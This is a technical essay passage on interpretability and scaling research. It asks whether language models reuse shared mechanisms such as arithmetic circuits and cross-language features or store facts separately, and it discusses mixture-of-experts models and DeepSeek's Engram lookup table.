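These figures illustrate the scheme and aren't measurements of Claude, but they show that heuristics fall between a table and a rule in size. The two-path scheme takes about a thirtieth of the table's space for both ranges. But it still grows with the range of numbers, while the rule doesn't.

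If compression were all that mattered, a model would go on to learn the rule. Two things may prevent this. First, the rule takes one step per digit, and a model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce its next token. Finzi and colleagues saw the same obstacle with cellular automata. Second, Llama 3 8B receives every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to carry between. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

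### The same addition in many places

An approximate mechanism can still be a shared one. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 also came on in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute when a measurement would end. In a list of references, it came on for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

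*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found wider reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. The model converts "six months after August" into 6 + 8, adds to get 14, and turns 14 into February in its late layers. The same neurons add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours, even though months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7. Copying activity from an ordinary sum into a question about months changed the answer as predicted.

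The model represents each number by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle

$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{2\pi n}{T}, \qquad \theta_T(a+b) = \theta_T(a)+\theta_T(b)$$

so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and a somewhat blurred reading of the circle with period 100 gives a rough position among the last two digits. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude look much like this, so "heuristics" and "circles" may partly be two descriptions of one mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such circular features but consider them only part of the mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Llama as several parallel computations that are ambiguous separately and settle the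 answer together.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and computer code. In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, neurons mostly kept the same heuristic in all three forms, though less so for division. Models share less between operations than between forms. In Llama 3 8B, about 45% of the neurons that matter for one operation matter for no other.

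All these descriptions simplify what happens in the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains models' comparisons of measurements as a weighted sum of cues, but warns that its methods cannot single out the mechanism a model uses. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are among these successes.

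### Sharing between languages

Comparing languages is one way to check whether models share mechanisms because their capacity is limited. A model could store the fact that "small" and "large" are opposites once for each language, or once for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used largely the same features each time, with separate features for the output language. They then replaced the features for opposites with the features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in all three languages, although the replacement features had to be set to about four to six times their normal strength.

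To measure sharing more broadly, they took paragraphs on many topics, along with translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

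If a shortage of room caused sharing, the smaller model should have shared more. The result, like the code lengths Qiu and colleagues measured, fits Sutskever's argument better than Hinton's. A larger model may share more because it has learned what a Chinese sentence and its English translation have in common, and a smaller model has not. But the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in training data as well as size, and the count depends on how well the features capture each model.

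### A test that separates the two routes

If a network uses one mechanism for several tasks, removing it should harm all of them, whereas if the network stores each task separately, removing one should leave the others mostly intact. Because of superposition, researchers also need to test unrelated tasks as a control and check which tasks fail together. Moving activity from one task to another is a stricter test, because a shared mechanism should then produce a particular new answer.

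The other sign of a shared mechanism is the cost of learning one more task. If L(A) is the number of bits the model needs for task A, and L(A, B) the number it needs for both, the cost of adding B is

$$\Delta = L(A,B) - L(A)$$

Sutskever's comparison also applies to what the model stores. Suppose a model can already add and now has to learn which month falls 0 to 99 months after a given one. A table would need 1,200 answers of 3.6 bits each, or about 4,300 bits. A model that reuses its addition needs only about 86 bits to turn the 12 months into numbers and back, plus a rule for returning to January after December.

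| Test | One shared mechanism | Separate entries, densely packed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what matters for task A | Tasks that need the same computation fail with it, and unrelated tasks mostly do not | Other tasks suffer according to how much their patterns overlap, whether or not they are related |
| Move an intermediate result from A into B | B's answer changes to the correct one for the new value | No predictable change |
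| Train on B after A | B takes far fewer bits than it would alone | B takes about as many bits as it would alone |

Addition in Llama and the concept of opposites in Claude pass the second test. Two-step facts give a mixed result on the third test. Each single fact in Wang and colleagues' data is the first step of 20 two-step questions and, on average, the second step of 20 others. By their account, a model that learns one new fact should be able to answer the first 20 questions without storing it again, but needs a second copy in the upper layers to answer the other 20. In a model whose layers share weights, one copy could be enough for all 40.

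Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, come close to running the third test. They trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger untrained model, and then trained the larger model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model became accurate at both operations and used the inserted addition circuits for both. This shows that training can build a new skill on an existing mechanism, but not that training from random weights would have produced a shared one.

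Researchers could turn this into a measurement of Δ by training three copies of the larger model on subtraction, showing each model each example once. One copy would start with the addition circuit, one with a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task on the same digits, and one with random weights. Each copy's summed training loss is its prequential code length for the subtraction problems. If the copy with the addition circuit needs many fewer bits than both of the others, the saving comes from the addition mechanism rather than from familiarity with digits.

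## Mixture-of-experts models and what the extra parameters buy

If limited capacity pushes a model towards shared mechanisms, adding parameters while training on the same text should make it memorize more and generalize less. Enlarging an ordinary model doesn't test this well, because a larger model also does more computation on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model leaves many of its weights unused on each token, so engineers can add parameters while keeping the computation per token about the same.

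### How routing adds room

Besides its attention part, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. An MoE model has many feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small component called the router. The router gives every expert a score s for the token x, and only the k experts with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up their outputs, with higher-scoring experts counting for more:

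$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k} g_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 10 million weights each, and every token goes to two of them. The experts have 640 million parameters in total, but only 20 million are active for each token. The total limits how much the layer can store, and the active parameters determine how much computation a token takes. On average, each expert trains on only one token in 32, whereas in a dense model every token uses every weight.

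Two models that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained at the Chinese company DeepSeek for *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* show how far this loosens step 1. One is a dense model with 4.1 billion weights, and the other is an MoE model with 26.7 billion. Both use 3.8 billion weights per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens, which is 64 tokens per parameter for the dense model and about 10 for the MoE model. At 3.6 bits per parameter and about 2 bits per token of text, the corpus holds roughly 35 times as much information as the dense model can store, and still five or six times as much as the MoE model can.

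### Why experts might help memory more than reasoning

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that experts improve memorization more than reasoning. They support this with two results about single-layer transformers.

In the memorization task, a model has to reproduce an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n sequences. Each token is a list of m random numbers. A dense transformer needs about n weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, because n arbitrary labels contain n bits.

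In an MoE model with K experts, the router can choose an expert from the signs of a few of the input numbers. Ten signs are enough to pick one of 1,024 experts. Because the inputs are random, each expert receives about n/K examples and needs about n/K weights to memorize them. The router needs m weights per expert, and every token uses the whole router. Ignoring logarithmic factors again,

$$\text{active}\approx\frac{n}{K}+Km,\qquad \text{total}\approx n+Km$$

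The number of active weights is smallest, about 2√(nm), when K = √(n/m). With 100 million examples and m = 100, the model has 1,000 experts of 100,000 weights each and a router with another 100,000. It uses about 200,000 weights for each input, while a dense model uses about 100 million. But the MoE model still has slightly more than 100 million weights in total, because each label takes up a bit wherever the model stores it. Experts therefore reduce the computation needed to retrieve stored information, but they don't increase how much each weight stores.

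The reasoning task concerns a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The model reads the list of lines and must decide whether some point is joined to both a given start and a given end. Comparing the start's neighbours with the end's neighbours is like two people checking whether their lists overlap, which in the worst case takes about as many bits of communication as there are points. In a one-layer transformer, all of this information has to pass through the output of the attention part at the last token. That output has m numbers (the width) from each of H attention heads, and each number has about log N bits, where N is the length of the sequence. For a graph with |V| points, the model therefore needs

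$$mH\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\frac{|V|}{\log N}$$

The experts receive only what the attention part passes on, so adding more of them cannot recover information that attention leaves out. A dense model of width |V| can solve the problem. Each token marks a point in a list of |V| places, attention averages the marks, and any place with two marks represents a point joined to both ends.

With the same total number of weights, an MoE model with K experts must be narrower than a dense one by a factor of about √K. For a graph of 1,000 points and a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the minimum width with one head is about 91, ignoring constant factors. A dense model of width 1,000 is wide enough, but an MoE model with the same total and 256 experts has a width of only about 63, which is below the minimum.

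The bound applies equally to a dense model of width 63, so it limits narrow models in general, and adding attention heads would help as much as adding width. It also covers only one layer, and a model with many layers, or one that writes out intermediate steps, can pass the information in stages. The theorem therefore implies little about what a large MoE model can compute.

### Phone books, shortest paths and real text

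Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on a task of each kind. For memorization, they used invented phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, each a five-letter name and an eight-digit number. They recorded the largest book from which a model could recall at least 90% of the numbers tested. The size of that book depended on total parameters, regardless of how many were active. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

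The dense model cannot have run out of capacity. Eight digits carry about 27 bits, so even the largest book holds about 80 million bits, which would fit in about 22 million weights at 3.6 bits each. Training lasted at most 15 epochs, so the test may have measured memorization speed more than capacity. In the modular division experiments, Song and Ye found that models with more spare capacity memorized much faster.

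Jelassi and colleagues tested reasoning by giving the models the lines of a random graph with 50 points and asking for the shortest path between two points. They trained the models on a million graphs and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mostly on the number of active weights.

They also trained dense and MoE models of up to 2.1 billion weights on about 65 billion tokens. One set of models trained mainly on educational web text, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and the other mainly on mathematics. On five tests of world knowledge, MoE models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of weights, though the MoE models used far fewer weights per token. This agrees with Li's measurements of rare facts, in which the total number of weights predicted recall better than the number of active weights. On nine tests of common sense and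 five of mathematics, MoE models did worse than dense models with the same total.

Lack of capacity cannot explain that difference, because models with the same total number of parameters have about the same capacity. The dense models do more computation per token, and each of their weights trains on every token instead of a small share of them. When Jelassi and colleagues also compared MoE and dense models that predicted new text equally well, the MoE models did better on knowledge and about the same on common sense and mathematics. Models with the same loss can therefore differ in how much they have memorized.

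The mathematics results also showed a sign of memorization. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on problems from a training set that the models had seen once with accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for MoE models than for dense models of the same total size. However, the training text also included other collections of solved problems, two of them three times, so some of the problems may have recurred in similar forms. The Wikipedia text and the training questions for the knowledge and common-sense tests also appeared three times, so the knowledge results reflect training on repeated material.

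Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared dense and MoE models of equal total size, about 85 million weights, trained for about 14 epochs on Wikipedia text. The dense model reached a perplexity of 29.36 and the best version of their MoE design reached 33.93, a difference of about 0.2 bits per token, but the dense model used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation. A dense model with the same active computation as the MoE model reached 34.49, within the range of the MoE versions, so the extra weights improved prediction very little in this case. Each expert had only one neuron, an extreme design, so the result may not hold for larger experts.

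How tokens were assigned to experts also mattered little. Perplexity rose only to 36.04 when a fixed rule, rather than a learned one, assigned the tokens. An expert therefore doesn't have to specialize in a subject for the model to use its weights.

### When more experts make mathematics worse

Dense and MoE models of the same width differ in both computation per token and number of parameters. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained 16-layer MoE models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active for each token, all on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and science.

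Adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed kept lowering the loss on both training text and new text. It also kept raising accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting inactive experts, which for this corpus means about 6 billion parameters. Similarly, in models trained mostly on Python code, adding more inactive experts made the programs worse once the active part was large.

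This is the MoE result closest to what the shortage argument predicts. With the training text fixed, adding parameters eventually harmed a general skill while recall of facts kept improving. But at 20 tokens per parameter, the corpus still holds roughly ten times what the weights can store, so the decline began when the models were still far too small to store their training text.

Nakamura and colleagues offer another explanation, that adding experts leaves each one with too little training. With 2 of 128 experts active, each expert trains on an average of one token in 64, or about 2 billion of the 125 billion. Storing facts may not take many tokens per expert, but learning a method for solving word problems probably does. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would help separate the explanations, because it would have the same capacity but train every weight on every token.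 In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, dense models of equal total size did better at mathematics. This favours the undertraining explanation, although the dense models also did more computation per token.

Among models with the same training loss, those that sent each token to more experts, and so used more computation, solved more word problems. Nakamura and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning and, separately, took the most common answer from 128 attempts. Both methods raised accuracy, but the models with too many experts still did worse than smaller ones. They expect the best design to have more experts when the corpus is larger, even for reasoning, so 20 tokens per parameter may not be right for much larger models.

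Memory and reasoning are also harder to separate than these studies suggest. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. Jelassi and colleagues count it as common-sense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorization. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on HellaSwag rose steadily with more experts, as it did on TriviaQA. A word problem can also depend on a stored fact, such as the number of days in a week.

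### Experts in larger models

The two DeepSeek models provide a test at a larger scale. Cheng and colleagues also trained two MoE models with a lookup table for short phrases. All four models have the same number of active weights, apart from their token tables, and were trained on the same text in the same order. The figures below the first two rows are percentages of correct answers.

| Measure | Dense | MoE | MoE with lookup table | MoE with larger lookup table |
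|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights (billions) | 4.1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Loss on new text (bits per token) | 2.55 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 2.32 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 64.3 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| BBH (a mixture of hard tasks) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
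| MATH (harder mathematics) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The MoE model beat the dense model by 15.8 points on TriviaQA and by 22.9 on GSM8K, so experts can help mathematics at least as much as recall. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of *Mixture of Parrots*, but it is compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that adding experts improved mathematics in their models up to a point. The MoE model here has about 10 tokens per total parameter, half the best ratio Nakamura and colleagues found. We can't tell whether fewer experts would have made it better at mathematics, because Cheng and colleagues did not report a version of this size with fewer experts and no table.

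The extra experts save about 0.19 bits per token, or about 51 billion bits over 262 billion tokens of similar text, which is about 2.2 bits for each of the 22.6 billion extra weights. By the MDL principle, the MoE model is therefore the better description of that much text only if a two-part code can describe its extra weights in less than 2.2 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits would not be enough, but a code of about 1 bit per weight, like those Qiu and colleagues found for dense models, would be.

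Current MoE models reason well, which is the most obvious objection to the idea that experts mainly store facts. Nakamura and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as MoE models, and Cheng and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the design had become the de facto standard for frontier models. These models show that having many inactive weights does not prevent good reasoning. But Jelassi and colleagues claimed only that experts help reasoning less than an equal number of active weights would. Testing that claim at this scale would require training a dense model with hundreds of billions of active weights on the same text, which would cost far more than training the MoE model.

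### Moving fixed phrases into a table

Cheng and colleagues named their lookup table Engram. They designed it to spare the model some work that ordinary transformers do in their early layers. In an example they take from earlier research, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents the last word as a country, then as part of a royal title, and identifies the person only at about the sixth layer. A table could supply this at once. Engram works in four steps:

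1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed arithmetic rule, called a hash function, turns each of these short phrases into row numbers in a very large table.
3. The model fetches the lists of numbers in those rows, which it has learned in training like its other weights.
4. A gate compares them with the model's current state and decides how much of them to add.

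If h is the model's state at that token and e the retrieved numbers, both rescaled to a standard size, the strength of the gate is

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot W_K e}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, W_K is a learned matrix and d is the width. The gate can therefore suppress an entry that doesn't suit the context. Each token fetches the same number of rows however long the table is, so a larger table adds total parameters with no extra computation per token.

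Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 experts available to the router in each layer and replaced them with a table of 5.7 billion weights. The new model did better on every test in their main comparison. In smaller models, they varied how the inactive weights were split between the experts and the table. Loss was lowest when the table had 20 to 25% of them, and higher when it had none or too large a share.

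Adding the table of phrases raised the score on BBH by 5 points and the score on PopQA by only 0.2. This is evidence against the idea that extra room for storage weakens general skills, because such a table is about as far from a shared algorithm as a model component can be, although phrases that hash to the same row do share its weights. Cheng and colleagues explain the result by the number of layers needed to recognize names. At the fifth layer, the model with the table represents the names of people and places much as the ordinary MoE model does at about the twelfth, which leaves more layers for other work. If they are right, the table mainly saved processing steps, which are limited in a transformer, as the work on arithmetic and cellular automata also showed.

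When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in the finished model, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on C3, a reading test whose answers are in the text. Many facts therefore seem to depend on the table. However, the model had never trained without it, and the researchers warn that removing it may also disturb skills unrelated to the stored facts, so they concentrate on factual and reading tests. The experiment does not show how much of the gain in mathematics depends on the table.

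Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added lookup memory to two already trained dense models of 7 and 8 billion weights and got mixed results in biology and chemistry. Accuracy on questions about laboratory procedures rose from 46% to 53% for the smaller model and stayed at 60% for the larger. The memory supplied missing associations in some cases and interfered with reasoning that already worked in others. These results are little evidence about DeepSeek's design, which includes the memory from the start of training.

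The table also keeps separate entries for different ways of saying the same thing, because *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* looks up exact phrases. *EngramEdit* (2026) therefore has to update the entries for several wordings together so that a corrected fact is available from all of them. It tests up to 5,000 corrections in a row. *FactorEngram* (2026) makes entries share weights by building each one from a common dictionary of components. In models of 340 million and 1 billion weights, this worked better overall than the original Engram. It compresses the table, since many phrases reuse the same components, but each lookup still returns only the entry for one phrase.

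*User as Engram* (2026) tested whether a model could combine two facts inserted into such a table. The model recalled 99.2% of the individual facts when asked directly. It was also tested on 63 pairs of facts where the answer to one led to the other. It got 90.6% right when the question happened to end in the words that trigger the second fact, because the lookup then found the answer without reasoning. When the model had to reason from the first fact to the second, it got 12.9% right.
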